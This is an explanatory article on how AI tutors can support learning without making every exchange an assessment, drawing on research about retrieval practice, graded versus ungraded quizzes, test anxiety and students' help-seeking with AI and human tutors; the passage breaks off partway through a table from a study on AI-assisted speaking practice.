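# AI tutors that support learning without turning every interaction into assessment

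## What an AI tutor does, and how practice differs from assessment

An AI tutor is software that helps someone learn through conversation, hints and practice problems. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on a lot of text to reply to what a person types. A student can ask it to explain photosynthesis, paste in a homework problem, or request ten questions on the causes of the First World War. A good tutor also asks the student questions, checks the answers and explains mistakes.

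Computers tutored students for decades before language models arrived. Most of the older programs, which researchers call intelligent tutoring systems, spot errors, offer hints, and choose the next problem based on an estimate of what the student knows. A few could hold a conversation, but *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (Vanacore, Closser, et al., 2026) points out that these were expensive to write. A developer can now make a fluent conversational tutor from an existing language model and a careful set of instructions, but the tutor will also have the model's faults. Vanacore and colleagues mention a tendency to help too much and difficulty working out what a student knows.

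Much of the hope for AI tutors rests on the results of human tutoring. Studies of human tutoring find average gains of 0.29 to 0.37 standard deviations (SD, the unit researchers use to compare effects on test scores; for a school programme, 0.1 SD is small and 0.3 SD is large). *Homework Helper or AI Tutor?*, from Stanford SCALE, a university group that studies tutoring, warns against assuming that software will produce the same gains. SCALE arranges tutoring by the amount of human contact, from a person who teaches with some AI help behind the scenes, to an AI tutor that a person oversees, to an AI tutor alone. There is less evidence for tutoring with less human contact. SCALE also lists what the strongest human programmes have in common, including tutors who use evidence of what the student understands to adjust their teaching. Tutoring therefore involves some kind of assessment from the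 start, whether a person or software does it.

### The kinds of tutor in use in late 2026

Many learners get AI tutoring through a general chatbot. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) announced study mode, a ChatGPT setting that works through a problem in steps instead of giving the answer. Google's Gemini has a similar setting, Guided Learning, which Google's *How Gemini's Guided Learning can help you study more effectively* describes as an interactive study partner. Anthropic's *Navigating AI in higher education together* advertises a learning mode for Claude. According to OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, the chatbot may ask what the learner already knows or where they got stuck, and on request it will quiz them one question at a time. If the learner has the memory feature on, it can draw on past chats. Learners can usually switch study mode off with a click, but parents can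 schedule study hours on a linked teenager's account, and some universities that buy ChatGPT for their students can make the mode compulsory. Teachers can't see chats on a student's personal account.

Other tutors are part of practice software. The best known is Khanmigo, from the nonprofit Khan Academy, which publishes free lessons and exercises. Students used to have to open Khanmigo themselves. In the Tennessee trial reported in *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), nearly all of them tried it at least once, but the median student used it on only a third of the days available. Access to it did not improve maths performance beyond practice alone (Barshay, 2026, *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*). In 2026 Khan Academy built the tutor into the practice problems. Teachers do get reports, which list how much of an assignment each student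 has completed and the student's best score. A student who fails four times and then succeeds therefore looks the same in the score column as one who succeeds at once.

Finally, a teacher can set up a tutor for a particular course. *Building AI tailored for education, with educators in the lead* (Mennuti, 2026) describes Google's version, in which the teacher picks the class materials the AI works from and then sees how each student and the whole class are doing. *Supporting students with connected AI tools for more personalized learning* (Kirtikar and Walport, 2026) describes a related product, the study notebook, which starts with a diagnostic quiz, builds short lessons around the gaps, and revises them based on further quiz results. Google planned for teachers to assign these notebooks and see who needed extra help.

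The kinds of AI tutor are becoming harder to tell apart. In August 2026, Google and Khan Academy launched teacher-controlled practice materials that run on Gemini (Carter, 2026, *Partnering with Khan Academy on building AI tools for classrooms*). Still, a reasonable first guess is that whoever set up the tutor can see what students do in it.

### One wrong answer

Suppose a learner working on 3/4 ÷ 1/2 types 3/8, and the tutor marks it wrong. The learner then types, "I don't get why you flip it."

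The learner has multiplied the fractions (3 × 1 over 4 × 2) instead of dividing them. The right answer is 3/2, because dividing by 1/2 means finding how many halves fit into three quarters, and one and a half do. "Flipping" is the school rule of turning the second fraction upside down and multiplying, so 3/4 ÷ 1/2 becomes 3/4 × 2/1, which is 6/4, or 3/2. The rule works because every whole contains two halves, so any quantity contains twice as many halves as wholes.

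A tutor could conclude little from the answer 3/8. The learner may have misread the division sign, forgotten to flip, or may believe that division always makes a number smaller, in which case 3/8 would have looked sensible. The message shows that the learner has met the rule but can't see the reason for it. The admission of confusion is therefore better evidence than the answer, and it is also the part a learner could most easily have left out.

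Vanacore and colleagues sketch how software might handle a moment like this. If the error looks like a slip by someone who knows the material, the tutor gives a light nudge and lets the learner find it. If it looks like a real gap, the tutor asks the learner to explain their working and uses the explanation to choose what help to give next. Either way, the software has to judge that 3/8 is wrong and guess why, so a tutor that didn't judge answers could not help with this problem.

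### Practice, graded assessment and the use of evidence

*Practice* is work a learner does to learn, and its result does not count towards a mark, placement or report. A *graded assessment* is a judgement of a learner that counts towards a mark, placement, report or other decision about them. The *stakes* are what the learner could gain or lose from the result.

"Assessment" alone is a much broader term. *Formative assessment and contingency in the regulation of learning processes* (Wiliam, 2014) follows the psychologist Lee Cronbach in treating an assessment as a procedure for making inferences. By that definition, the tutor's reading of 3/8 is an assessment, even though it doesn't count toward a mark. It differs from an exam in how someone uses the inference. Education researchers distinguish *formative use*, which means using evidence about a learner to decide what to teach next, from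 *summative use*, which means using it to record or certify what the learner has achieved.

The philosopher Michael Scriven introduced the terms in 1967 to describe the evaluation of school curricula. Two years later the psychologist Benjamin Bloom applied the distinction to short classroom tests. Bloom accepted that teachers might grade such tests, but thought the tests helped teaching much more when kept separate from grading.

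Wiliam calls it a category mistake to sort tests into formative and summative, so a tutor can't simply stick to the formative kind. The same question can serve either purpose. In the definition Wiliam developed with Paul Black, an assessment functions formatively to the extent that teachers, learners or their peers use the evidence to make better or better-founded decisions about the next step in teaching. In the earlier example of 3/4 ÷ 1/2, a teacher who sees the answer 3/8 and gets out strips of paper to show halves fitting into three quarters has used it formatively. A teacher who enters it in the gradebook as zero out of one has used it summatively, and the same teacher could do both.

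The design of questions still matters. Wiliam thinks assessments designed to establish a student's level are usually poor guides to what to do next. Conversely, a tutor that doesn't know whether 3/8 was a slip or a misconception can still be right to ask for the working, since that is a sensible next step in both cases.

*Assessing Assessment Theories* (Taras, 2012) rejects defining the terms by function. Taras argues that nobody can guarantee who will use a result, when, or for what, and that people can put an old result to a new use years later. Taras would instead base assessment on its process, meaning the criteria and standards behind the judgement, because an assessor can control and explain these. Taras also worries about informal classroom judgements, because they end up in reports that parents and future teachers read but get little of the checking that goes into a national exam.

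The objection doesn't refute Wiliam, whose definition depends on how evidence is actually used, whatever anyone intended. But a learner about to type "I don't get why you flip it" wants to know what *will* happen to that sentence, and the definition can only be applied afterwards. This matters less in an ordinary classroom, where a muttered remark is soon forgotten, than in a chat, where the log remains.

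Harlen and Gardner are more relaxed, arguing in *Assessment to support learning* that teachers' own assessments can successfully serve both uses. They may well be right that the same evidence can serve both, but learners may produce different evidence once they know about both uses.

### Being asked, being watched, and having it count

When students complain that a tutor feels like a test, they could mean that it keeps asking them questions, that somebody is watching, or that the result will count. These often occur together, but they don't have to.

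A learner with flashcards might answer forty questions in an evening. Nobody else sees the answers, and nothing depends on them. A quiz on a personal chatbot account is similar, except that the software may save the chat.

A teacher can observe students without asking them questions. Mennuti describes controls that let a teacher lock a class's laptops to one program and see students' work in it. A student who spends the lesson reading an approved article in that program is being observed, even though they have no questions to answer and won't get a mark. *Visibility* means who can see what a learner does in practice, whether or not anyone grades it.

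A result can count toward a grade even when nobody asked a question or watched the work. For example, a student might choose a topic for a history project, write it at home, and hand it in for a third of the course mark.

*Want Students to Think With AI?* (Kentz, 2026), an essay by a teacher who wants higher stakes, describes two arrangements. In one, Kentz required students to use AI tools, told them he would monitor the conversations, and gave them feedback but no grade. He saw "the beginnings of meaningful engagement". In the other, 21 final-year students at a Swiss school handed in their full ChatGPT transcripts and were graded on how precisely they asked questions and how critically they handled the replies. Kentz calls this a small pilot without a control group, so it can show that the arrangement is workable but not that the grade made anyone think harder.

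### What the exchange leaves behind

The fraction exchange takes perhaps a minute. A tutor that keeps a *practice record* (the answers, messages, timings and estimates from a session) could store all of the following from it.

| In the record | Possible formative use | Possible summative use |
|---|---|---|
| The answer 3/8, marked wrong | Ask for the working, or set a similar problem | Zero out of one on a homework score |
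| "I don't get why you flip it" | Explain how many halves fit into three quarters | A line in a school report about weak understanding of fractions |
| Time taken and hints opened | Spot a learner who is stuck or guessing | A mark for effort |
| The tutor's new, lower estimate of the learner's skill with fractions | Choose the next problem | Placement in a lower maths group |
| The whole conversation | Reteach the topic, if ten students hit the same wall | A grade for the quality of the chat |

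The company behind the tutor might use the data for its own purposes, such as training later models, though Mennuti writes that Google never does this with data from its education accounts.

Teachers have good reasons to want the middle column, and some reasons to want the right-hand one. EdSurge's *A New Classroom Use for Artificial Intelligence* argues that a right answer reveals little about how a student got there, that a teacher with a full class catches only a small part of the reasoning, and that some of that reasoning now happens in a chat the teacher can't see. If the tutor keeps the fraction exchange private, a teacher who could have cleared up the confusion in two minutes never hears of it. Grading practice could also be fairer, because weeks of practice contain far more evidence than a single test, and a student who freezes in exams might prefer a judgement based on all of it.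 Kentz adds that optional, ungraded tutoring competes with chatbots that simply give the answer.

Other chatbots also create a difficulty for graded tutoring. Learners may hide confusion from anyone who judges them, and a learner who suspects that the chat will end up in a report can do this easily. Instead of asking the tutor about flipping, they can get 3/2 from another chatbot and enter that. The tutor would then raise its estimate of the learner's skill, and the teacher's report would show a correct answer.

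## Practice questions, grades and stakes

Trying to answer a question is one of the better ways to learn the answer, even if nobody marks the attempt. An AI tutor that asked fewer questions could feel less like a test, but learners would lose some of that benefit. The evidence on whether marking increases or reduces the benefit is more mixed.

### Why answering helps

*Retrieval practice* means learning by recalling material instead of rereading it. A student does this by closing the history book and writing down the causes of the First World War, or by answering a tutor's question. In a review of the field, Karpicke (2025) writes that testing "does more than merely assess learning".

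Vanderbilt University's *Test-enhanced learning*, a guide for university teachers, describes the classic demonstration, a 2006 experiment by the psychologists Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke. Students spent four short periods on a passage. One group read it in every period. Another read it for three periods and then wrote down all they could remember. A third read it in the first period only and spent the other three recalling it, with no feedback. Students took the final test either five minutes or a week later.

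| What students did | Recalled after five minutes | Recalled after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Read in all four periods | 83% | 40% |
| Read in three, recalled in one | 78% | 56% |
| Read in one, recalled in three | 71% | 61% |

Students who reread a passage remembered more of it after five minutes than students who practiced recalling it. A week later the rereaders remembered much less, even though they had gone through the passage about fourteen times and the recall group only three or four. The rereaders had also been the most confident that they would remember it.

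Robert Bjork's explanation is that a memory has two strengths: how firmly it is stored and how easily it comes to mind right now. When a learner struggles to recall something and succeeds, the effort makes the storage firmer. Rereading makes a passage come to mind easily, which feels like learning, but it does less for storage.

In classroom studies, writing an answer from memory and picking one from a list help about equally, so the effort of recall can't fully explain why practice questions work. Questions may also help by giving learners another look at the material, by letting them practice the kind of thinking the exam will require, or by showing them that they know less than they thought, so they study harder. Several of these explanations could hold at once.

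Practice questions can also help people learn the material that follows. In a 2008 experiment by Karl Szpunar and colleagues, people studied five lists of words. Those who recalled each list before moving on remembered twice as many words from the fifth list as those who did maths problems in between. A tutor that asks a question after explaining one idea may therefore be preparing the learner for the next one.

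### Quizzes in real classrooms

Quizzes that help people remember a passage in a laboratory may not help them pass a course, so researchers have also studied quizzes in classrooms. *Testing (Quizzing) Boosts Classroom Learning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2021) pooled 222 classroom studies with 48,478 students. On average, quizzes raised later exam results by 0.50 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 69th percentile.

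| Condition | Average gain from quizzing (SD) |
|---|---|
| Compared with no extra activity | 0.61 |
| Compared with rereading or restudying | 0.33 |
| Compared with note-taking, concept maps and similar | 0.10 (could be zero) |
| Quiz gave the right answers afterwards | 0.54 |
| Quiz gave no feedback | 0.37 |
| Quizzed once on the same material | 0.44 |
| Quizzed three or more times | 0.64 |
| Unlimited attempts | 0.76 |
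| Quiz counted towards the grade or a reward | 0.44 |
| Quiz did not count | 0.48 |

A gain of half a standard deviation is suspiciously large for something that takes so few resources. Much of it comes from comparing quizzes with nothing. The gain is smaller (0.32 SD) on exam material that the quizzes didn't cover. It is larger in studies that compared quizzed and unquizzed topics for the same students (0.67 SD) than in studies that compared different groups of students (0.42 SD).

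A newer, more cautious review, *Testing frequency and student achievement* (Dietrichson, Seerup and colleagues, 2026), covered only primary and secondary schools and excluded studies whose final test gave the quizzed group an unfair advantage. It estimated the gain over taking no practice tests at 0.22 SD when comparing different groups of students and 0.46 SD when the same students served as their own comparison. Almost all the tests were low-stakes and meant to help teaching. For a school pupil using a tutor, 0.22 is probably the better estimate, and it is still a good result for a school programme.

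Dietrichson and colleagues also found signs, which they call exploratory, that practice tests help less when the material is complex or when the alternative is itself an active way of learning. Complexity could plausibly matter because dividing fractions means holding several connected ideas in mind at once, whereas learning a list of capital cities means learning separate facts. A beginner may be better off studying a worked example than struggling with a question, because the struggle uses up the attention needed to connect the ideas. The learner who typed "I don't get why you flip it" may be in this position, and five more fraction problems straight away might teach them very little.

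### When the answers count

The stakes were low for Roediger and Karpicke's students. In *Retrieval (Sometimes) Enhances Learning*, Hinze and Rapp (2014) tested whether pressure would spoil the effect. Students read biology texts, then either reread them, took low-stakes quizzes, or took quizzes where their payment depended on how well they did.

Both quizzed groups scored equally well on the quizzes, so the marks would not have shown a teacher any problem. But the low-stakes group did better on the final test, and was the only group to beat the students who had simply reread the material. The suggested explanation is that worrying about performance takes some attention away from learning.

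That result doesn't hold everywhere, so it doesn't justify a rule against ever grading practice. In the classroom studies that Yang and colleagues pooled, quizzes helped about as much when they counted toward grades (0.44) as when they didn't (0.48), a difference well within chance.

*Test-Enhanced Learning and Incentives in Biology Education* reports an attempt to find the laboratory effect in a real course. Unit exams made up 21% of the course points for 142 biology students in one semester and 10% for 372 students in the next. On the final exam, students scored 73% on content that earlier tests had covered and 65% on content they hadn't, so testing seems to have helped. The extra points made no difference, and anxious students were no more sensitive to them than anyone else.

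Neither piece of evidence fully answers a tutor designer's question. Yang and colleagues classed a quiz as "high-stake" if it contributed to the course grade or earned a reward. That includes even a quiz worth a fraction of a mark, which few students would worry about. Almost half the results in their review came from studies that did not report whether the quizzes counted. The biology course compared graded exams with exams worth twice as much, but had no ungraded version of the same exams.

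Students in a course can also study more when they know that a quiz counts, while people in a laboratory simply read a text and answer under pressure. The extra studying could make up for the harm done by the pressure, which would explain why the harm appears in the laboratory but not in the course. None of these studies separated the effect of studying from the effect of pressure, so this explanation remains a guess.

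Stakes can also change whether students practise by testing themselves. In *Effects of Test Anxiety on Self-Testing and Learning Performance* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), 25 statistics students received a list of 20 topics for their mid-term exam and chose either a practice test or a summary to read for each one. Half the topics would count towards the course grade. Students chose the practice test for 55% of the topics that didn't count and 35% of those that did.

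In a follow-up, 36 students learned lists of names of body parts, knowing that their groupmates would see their final scores on some lists but not others. They tested themselves less on the lists their groupmates would see (28% versus 43%) and remembered about ten percentage points less of those lists at the end.

Both experiments are small, but the behaviour makes sense if students see tests as a way to check what they know and rereading as a way to learn it, as surveys suggest most do. When a lot is at stake, they choose rereading because it seems safer, but it is the wrong method. A tutor that asks the questions removes that choice, provided the learner keeps using it.

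### Do quizzes make students anxious?

*Do Practice Tests (Quizzes) Reduce or Provoke Test Anxiety?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) combined 24 studies with 3,374 participants and found that students who had taken practice tests were 0.52 SD less anxious about the real test, although teachers often worry that frequent quizzes will frighten students. In one survey that the review describes, 72% of 1,404 middle and high school students said that quizzes in class made them less nervous about unit tests, and 6% said quizzes made them more nervous.

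Students who take quizzes know more by the time of the exam and have a better idea of what it will look like. Either could explain the drop in anxiety. The evidence is more limited outside classrooms, and a laboratory study with over a thousand participants found no effect. Dietrichson and colleagues found only one study of school testing frequency that met their criteria and measured anxiety.

However, practice quizzes can be stressful even when they make students calmer about the exam. Yang and colleagues combined two laboratory studies that asked people how they felt during practice, and found that quizzing was more stressful than rereading by 0.60 SD. In Hinze and Rapp's experiment, this was true even of students who knew that the quiz couldn't affect their bonus, so removing the grade doesn't remove all the pressure from a question.

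Repeating practice tests seems to reduce the anxiety they cause. The 2023 review describes a psychology course in which students either reread the key statements from each lecture three times or took three practice tests on them, with the same questions each time. The students taking tests were more anxious than those rereading in the first round, equally anxious in the second, and less anxious in the third. Their test scores rose from 24% to 68% to 82%.

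The review also found that students considered ungraded quizzes less stressful than graded ones, and over 90% in one course agreed that being able to retake a quiz made them feel more secure. Easier quizzes seemed to calm students more than hard ones, though few studies address this.

Evidence on AI feedback and test anxiety is sparse. In a master's thesis, *Supporting Cognitive Test Anxiety in Self-Regulated Learning*, Corleta (2026) followed 41 people preparing for a competitive university entrance exam in Brazil. Over three weeks, anxiety drifted down among those who got AI feedback and up among those who got feedback from a human tutor. Neither change was reliable on its own, but the difference between the groups was. The groups were so small that this result justifies a larger trial and not much more.

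### What a grade does to interest and understanding

Quiz studies mostly measure exam scores. An older line of research examines how expecting a grade affects learners' interest and depth of understanding. Much of it draws on self-determination theory, which Deci, Vallerand and colleagues (1991) apply to schools in *Motivation and Education*. According to this theory, people learn best when they want to learn and feel that they are choosing to, and outside pressure can weaken both the desire and the sense of choice.

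In the experiment most relevant to a tutor, Wendy Grolnick and Richard Ryan (1987) asked 91 fifth-graders, aged about ten or eleven, to read a passage from a social studies text. They told some children nothing about having to learn it, others that they would get questions about it but no grade, and the rest that they would take a graded test.

Both groups that expected questions remembered more facts straight afterwards. But the children who expected a grade were less interested in the text, understood its ideas less well and felt more pressure. About a week later, they had also forgotten more of the facts than the others. The children who expected questions without a grade understood the ideas about as well as children who did not expect a test.

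This is one experiment with one kind of text. Flink, Boggiano and Barrett (1990) list several other experiments in which rewards or evaluation reduced creativity or conceptual learning, but they also cite one with the opposite result.

The form of feedback also matters. In 1988 Ruth Butler gave Israeli pupils of about eleven or twelve one of three kinds of feedback on the same work: a written comment, a grade, or both. Pupils who got only comments stayed interested and did better on later tasks. Pupils who got a grade generally showed less interest and did worse on those tasks, even when the grade came with a comment. One common reading is that pupils look at the grade, compare it with their friends' grades and ignore the comment.

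In the Swiss experiments in *Autonomy and Task Performance*, 209 pupils in grades seven to nine solved anagrams under standard grading, generous grading or no grading, according to TIE, a publication for international school teachers. Pupils who received generous grades or none were more interested afterwards, and keener to continue, than pupils under standard grading. Low grades may therefore account for much of the harm from grading. The reasons seemed to differ between the two groups, though. Pupils without grades felt freer, which accounted for both their interest and their wish to continue. For pupils with generous grades, success accounted for their interest but not for their wish to continue.

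A 2021 meta-analysis by Alison Koenka and colleagues found that students who got grades did better than students who got no feedback, but were less motivated. Compared with students who got comments, they did worse and were less motivated. The effect of a grade therefore depends on what it would replace. A teacher with 150 essays to mark by Monday may have no time for comments, in which case grades should improve achievement but somewhat reduce motivation. An AI tutor can comment on every answer in seconds, so there is much less reason for it to give grades.

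### Do high stakes cancel the gain?

In ordinary courses, high stakes don't seem to cancel part of what quizzing adds to exam scores. Attaching a modest number of marks to a quiz seems neither to increase nor to reduce what students learn from it. Hinze and Rapp showed in a short experiment that pressure can wipe out the benefit of retrieval practice, but the classroom data suggest that graded quizzes don't usually do so.

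The rule might still hold for understanding, as opposed to scores. Grolnick and Ryan found that grading mainly harmed children's grasp of ideas. Yang and colleagues report that quizzes help with concepts as well as facts, but they report this separately from the effect of stakes. A grade that helped students cram facts but hurt their grasp of ideas could leave the average almost unchanged. Finding out would require running graded and ungraded versions of the same quiz in the same course, and testing facts and ideas separately.

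Grading a tutor's questions adds no measurable learning once the learner is answering them, and it brings more stress, less interest and possibly shallower understanding. These are better reasons not to grade than the claim that grades stop people learning. Learners may also stop admitting confusion when a tutoring chat is graded, an effect that quiz experiments can't measure.

### Work that doesn't count is easy to skip

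The benefit of practice questions depends on the learner answering them. In most of the classroom studies, a teacher handed out the quiz and everybody took it, but many students at home with a tutor will do something else. Yang and colleagues found that quizzes tended to help more in class than outside it (0.51 against 0.40 SD), and one reason they give is that nobody supervises quizzes taken outside class.

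Students don't often choose this kind of practice on their own. When Jeffrey Karpicke and colleagues surveyed American university students in 2009, only 1% named recalling material as their best study strategy. The 2021 review also describes two sections of a sociology course. Attendance stayed at about 90% in the section with daily quizzes but fell from about 90% to 66% in the section without them.

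*Participation in Voluntary Re-quizzing Is Predictive of Increased Performance on Cumulative Assessments* describes biology students whose instructors reopened graded online quizzes as ungraded practice near exam time. Students who went back to the quizzes did better on two exams, even allowing for their earlier results and initial knowledge. But students who volunteer for extra practice may also be better organised, and adjusting for past marks doesn't fully remove that difference. The students who most need the practice may also never open it.

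This is a serious argument for making some practice count. A teacher who gives a few marks for quizzes probably does little harm to learning and may get many more students to take them. A compromise is to give credit for doing the work, whether or not the answers are right. Students then have a reason to start and lose no marks for a wrong answer, though they can also get the credit by typing nonsense. Low effort is a persistent problem in trials of AI tutors too, as a later section shows.

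### What follows for a tutor

A tutor should ask questions often, mostly after it has taught something. Quizzes after a lesson helped more than quizzes before it (0.54 against 0.19 SD). In the classroom studies, each extra quiz on the same material was associated with a further gain of about 0.08 SD. No study settles how many questions a session should contain, and every question takes time from explaining. A sensible pattern would be to ask a question or two after each new idea, then ask about it again some days later.

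The learner working on 3/4 ÷ 1/2 needs an explanation first. The tutor might work through how many halves fit into three quarters, then ask how many quarters fit into one and a half (six). A few days later, it could ask the learner to solve 2/3 ÷ 1/6 and explain why flipping the second fraction and multiplying works. If the exam requires written explanations, the tutor should ask for them too, since quizzes helped more when they matched the exam's format.

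The tutor should also tell the learner, before the first question, whether the answers count. Grolnick and Ryan changed what children got out of a text with little more than a few sentences of instruction. The tutor could say, "I'll ask you questions as we go, because recalling things helps you remember them. Your answers don't count towards your mark." The first sentence is worth including because most students think questions exist to measure them. The second must be true, so if a school uses the answers in a report, the tutor must say so. If only one exercise counts, the tutor should label it before the learner starts it.

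Unlimited attempts fit the evidence well. In the 2021 review, quizzes that allowed them had a larger average gain than quizzes that covered the same material a set number of times. However, only 28 of the 573 results involved unlimited attempts, and the courses that allowed them may have differed in other ways. Students find retakes reassuring, but they can keep guessing until they get the right answer, so the tutor should change the numbers or the wording each time. The case for retakes also makes Khan Academy's habit of reporting only a student's best score look better, because failed attempts don't count against the student.

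The case against a running score is weaker because it is inferred from the work on grades, and none of these experiments tested one. "6 out of 9" at the top of the screen is a grade that changes with every answer, and it gives the learner a reason to stop while ahead or to avoid a hard question. Without a running score, the tutor should still say whether each answer is right, because quizzes that gave the correct answers helped more than quizzes that didn't. The learner who types 3/8 should find out at once that it is wrong and then get help understanding why. The tutor can show progress by listing what the learner can now do and what it will ask about again next week.

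## How learners behave when they feel observed

A pupil who doesn't mind getting long division wrong at the kitchen table may refuse to try it at the whiteboard, even if neither attempt is graded. Psychologists call the worry that an observer will judge you *evaluation apprehension*. Removing grades from practice doesn't eliminate this worry, because somebody may still be watching.

Evaluation apprehension could change what a learner asks, admits and attempts. The learner who typed "I don't get why you flip it" showed the tutor what to explain. If they had expected a teacher to read the chat, they might have asked for the next step instead, or said nothing and applied the rule without understanding it. They might also have stuck to easy problems, because a run of right answers looks better than a mixed record.

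In *Social friction vs. cognitive efficiency*, Qi and Zhao (2026) describe asking a question in front of others as a risk, because it shows what the asker doesn't know. People protect themselves by hedging, apologising, or listing everything they have already tried, which takes attention away from the problem. Some decide it is safer not to ask.

Learners may care what people who can read the chat afterwards think of them, even though a chatbot doesn't judge them for asking the same thing three times.

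### Asking for help in private

Students who most need help are often reluctant to ask for it. *Can We Chat Privately?* (Moore, Sanders and Looby) describes a 1988 study in which the psychologists Stuart Karabenick and John Knapp found that the students who struggled most were less likely to seek help than those who struggled moderately. The psychologists suspected that embarrassment and low self-worth were the reasons.

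In another study that year, they had students choose between help from a person and automated help from a computer. They concluded that when students are likely to fail, the privacy of a computer can make them more willing to seek help.

This is the best early evidence that a tutoring program can reach students who avoid teachers. However, a student in 1988 had good reason to think nobody else would see a request typed into a computer, and as Moore and colleagues point out, people can no longer assume this. Privacy also may not explain the whole effect, since a computer, unlike a person, can't get impatient or feel put upon.

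In an experiment reported in *Help Seeking*, Shapiro (1978) gave people a task that involved judging how neurotic others were and told them, falsely, that they were doing badly. They could get help by consulting a set of guidelines. Shapiro separately varied whether their performance was public and whether consulting the guidelines was public.

In Shapiro's study, people were most likely to seek help when their performance was public and their help-seeking was private. Concern for reputation could explain this, since a public failure gives people a reason to want help and private help lets them get it without admitting they needed it. A tutor could copy this arrangement by showing a teacher which problems a student eventually solved while keeping the student's questions private. The task had little to do with school, so the arrangement still needs testing with students.

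Privacy worries can also put off anxious students who might otherwise use a chat service. Moore and colleagues surveyed 532 students at an American university about the library's live chat with staff. Students who were more anxious about finding information were more likely to say they would use the chat, but they also worried more about privacy.

With those worries held constant, each extra point on a five-point anxiety scale raised the odds of a higher rating for intended use by 51%, while each extra point of privacy worry lowered them by 29%. The survey measured only students' intentions, and people who say they care about privacy often act as if they don't.

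### Cameras, mirrors and interest

Being watched can also make an activity less appealing. In *Turning play into work* (1975), Mark Lepper and David Greene gave 80 preschool children a new activity. Some children expected a chance to play with very attractive toys as a reward, and others got the same reward as a surprise. Separately, the researchers told some of the children that a television camera would monitor them. Both the expected reward and the camera could reduce the children's later interest in the activity, even though the camera was not used to grade them.

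Plant and Ryan (1985), in *Intrinsic motivation and the effects of self‐consciousness, self‐awareness, and ego‐involvement*, found that people were less interested in doing something for its own sake when they were under video surveillance, in front of a mirror, or led to feel that their self-worth depended on how well they did. Because the mirror had this effect without an observer, anything that keeps drawing learners' attention to themselves may do some of the damage that an observer does, which would be another reason to leave a running score off the screen.

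Enzle and Anderson (1993) found that surveillance reduced people's interest when they took it as an attempt to control them, but not when they put it down to curiosity. If this also holds for tutoring chats, and students believe the teacher, saying "I read these to find out which of my explanations aren't working" should do less harm than saying "I read these to make sure you're doing the work".

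These experiments don't transfer neatly to homework. They used activities that people already found at least somewhat interesting, and a student who dislikes fractions has less interest to lose. The sessions were short, whereas students spend years in classrooms where a teacher can see them. The experiments also measured interest rather than learning.

### What people type when only a chatbot replies

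Students who fear criticism seem to turn to AI. Hu and Li (2026), in *AI feedback-seeking and learning engagement in art education*, surveyed 315 students in higher education who had recently studied art and used AI. Those who were more afraid of negative judgement were more likely to avoid asking people for help, and those who avoided people were more likely to ask AI for feedback. Fear had no reliable link with asking AI for feedback once the researchers accounted for this avoidance.

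This fits Karabenick and Knapp's findings, though one survey can't establish which came first. Students who enjoy using AI may have stopped asking their teachers.

Students may not tell a chatbot more about what they don't understand. Qi and Zhao compared how people write to chatbots with how they write on Stack Exchange, a public question-and-answer site where users build reputations. They used 30,000 dialogue turns from a large collection of chatbot conversations and from Stack Exchange forums about academic life, psychology and cognitive science. People used almost no hedges or polite language with chatbots, but they didn't admit ignorance more freely. They mostly gave orders, such as "Explain this".

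Relief from judgement is one of several possible explanations. Stack Exchange expects people to show what they have tried before asking, which forces them to describe their difficulty. People using the two sites may also have wanted different things, and few people feel obliged to be polite to software. The chatbot conversations were also not completely private, since researchers collected and studied them.

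Still, the finding points to a problem for tutors. An audience gives people a reason to hide their confusion but also a reason to explain it, so without one they may do neither. A tutor can do much less with "Explain dividing fractions" than with "I don't get why you flip it". A private tutor should therefore ask learners where they got stuck.

### The same tutor as a human and as an AI

Human and AI tutors are usually hard to compare because they give different help. Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026), in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, avoided this problem by using one human tutor for both. They recruited 27 students from introductory programming courses. Each had two text-chat sessions of about half an hour, in which they read short pieces of Python code and explained in plain English what it did.

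The researchers told the students that one tutor was a person and the other an AI, and varied which came first. In fact, the same researcher typed the replies in both sessions, using the same guidelines. To explain why the "AI" was so slow, the researchers said they had delayed its replies to give students time to think.

After ten students, the tutor began to worry that knowing which role to play might affect the replies. From the eleventh student on, the tutor no longer knew which label the student had seen. The chat logs from before and after the change showed no clear difference in how supportive or informal the tutor was.

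After each session, the students rated the tutor on four scales. The table gives the median score, meaning the score of the middle student.

| Scale (maximum score) | "Human" tutor | "AI" tutor | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the student's own choices and views (36) | 29 | 27 | 0.079 |
| Feeling competent (12) | 10 | 10 | 0.805 |
| Feeling connected to the tutor (24) | 19 | 16 | 0.038 |
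| Enjoyment (12) | 11 | 10 | 0.048 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the label had no effect. Testing four scales makes it more likely that at least one will show a large difference by chance, so the researchers required a p-value below 0.0125. None of the scales met that standard. But with only 27 students, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

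The interviews reveal more about evaluation apprehension. Five students reported more pressure or anxiety with the "human" tutor. One said that with an AI, "I could make so many mistakes and it wouldn't judge". Another didn't want to overwhelm the human with questions and felt more comfortable sending the AI several messages at once.

However, some students found the pressure useful. One said knowing there was a person behind the messages made them try harder, and another felt more pressure to do the work properly. Seven students spelled things out more for the AI, because they expected a human to understand them with less explanation. Three did the opposite. One of these three felt a need to organise their thoughts before sending them to the human but expected the AI to do the organising. Fourteen of the 27 said they behaved the same way with both tutors.

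Vu and colleagues didn't check whether the students believed what they had been told about the tutors. Several thought the "human" sounded like an AI. One called it "scripted", and another suspected it was an AI. If many students had doubts, the experiment would underestimate the effect of believing that a person is there. The researcher who played the tutor also analysed the interviews. Nobody measured what the students learned.

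The results are also hard to apply to a school because the "AI" session was never private. The students knew they were in a study, and they went through their chat logs with an interviewer afterwards. The experiment changed who seemed to be replying, not who would read the chat. It therefore can't show what happens when students use a real AI tutor that doesn't judge them, but their chats are read by a teacher who might.

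### Expecting to speak for a grade

Language learners are a natural group to study because speaking a foreign language badly in front of others is embarrassing. Wang and Li (2026), in *AI-Assisted Speaking Practice and Human-Directed Communicative Readiness*, asked 726 students to imagine that they would have a five-minute English discussion with two other students the following week, with ten minutes to prepare. Some imagined preparing with an AI voice assistant that answered them and gave feedback, and others imagined recording themselves on a phone. For some, the discussion would count towards their course grade, and for the rest it was ungraded practice.

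The students then rated how anxious they would feel and how willing they would be to speak.

| Imagined preparation | Is the discussion graded? | Expected anxiety | Willingness to speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI voice assistant | No | 2.70 | 3.60 |
| AI voice assistant | Yes | 2.95 | 3.55 |
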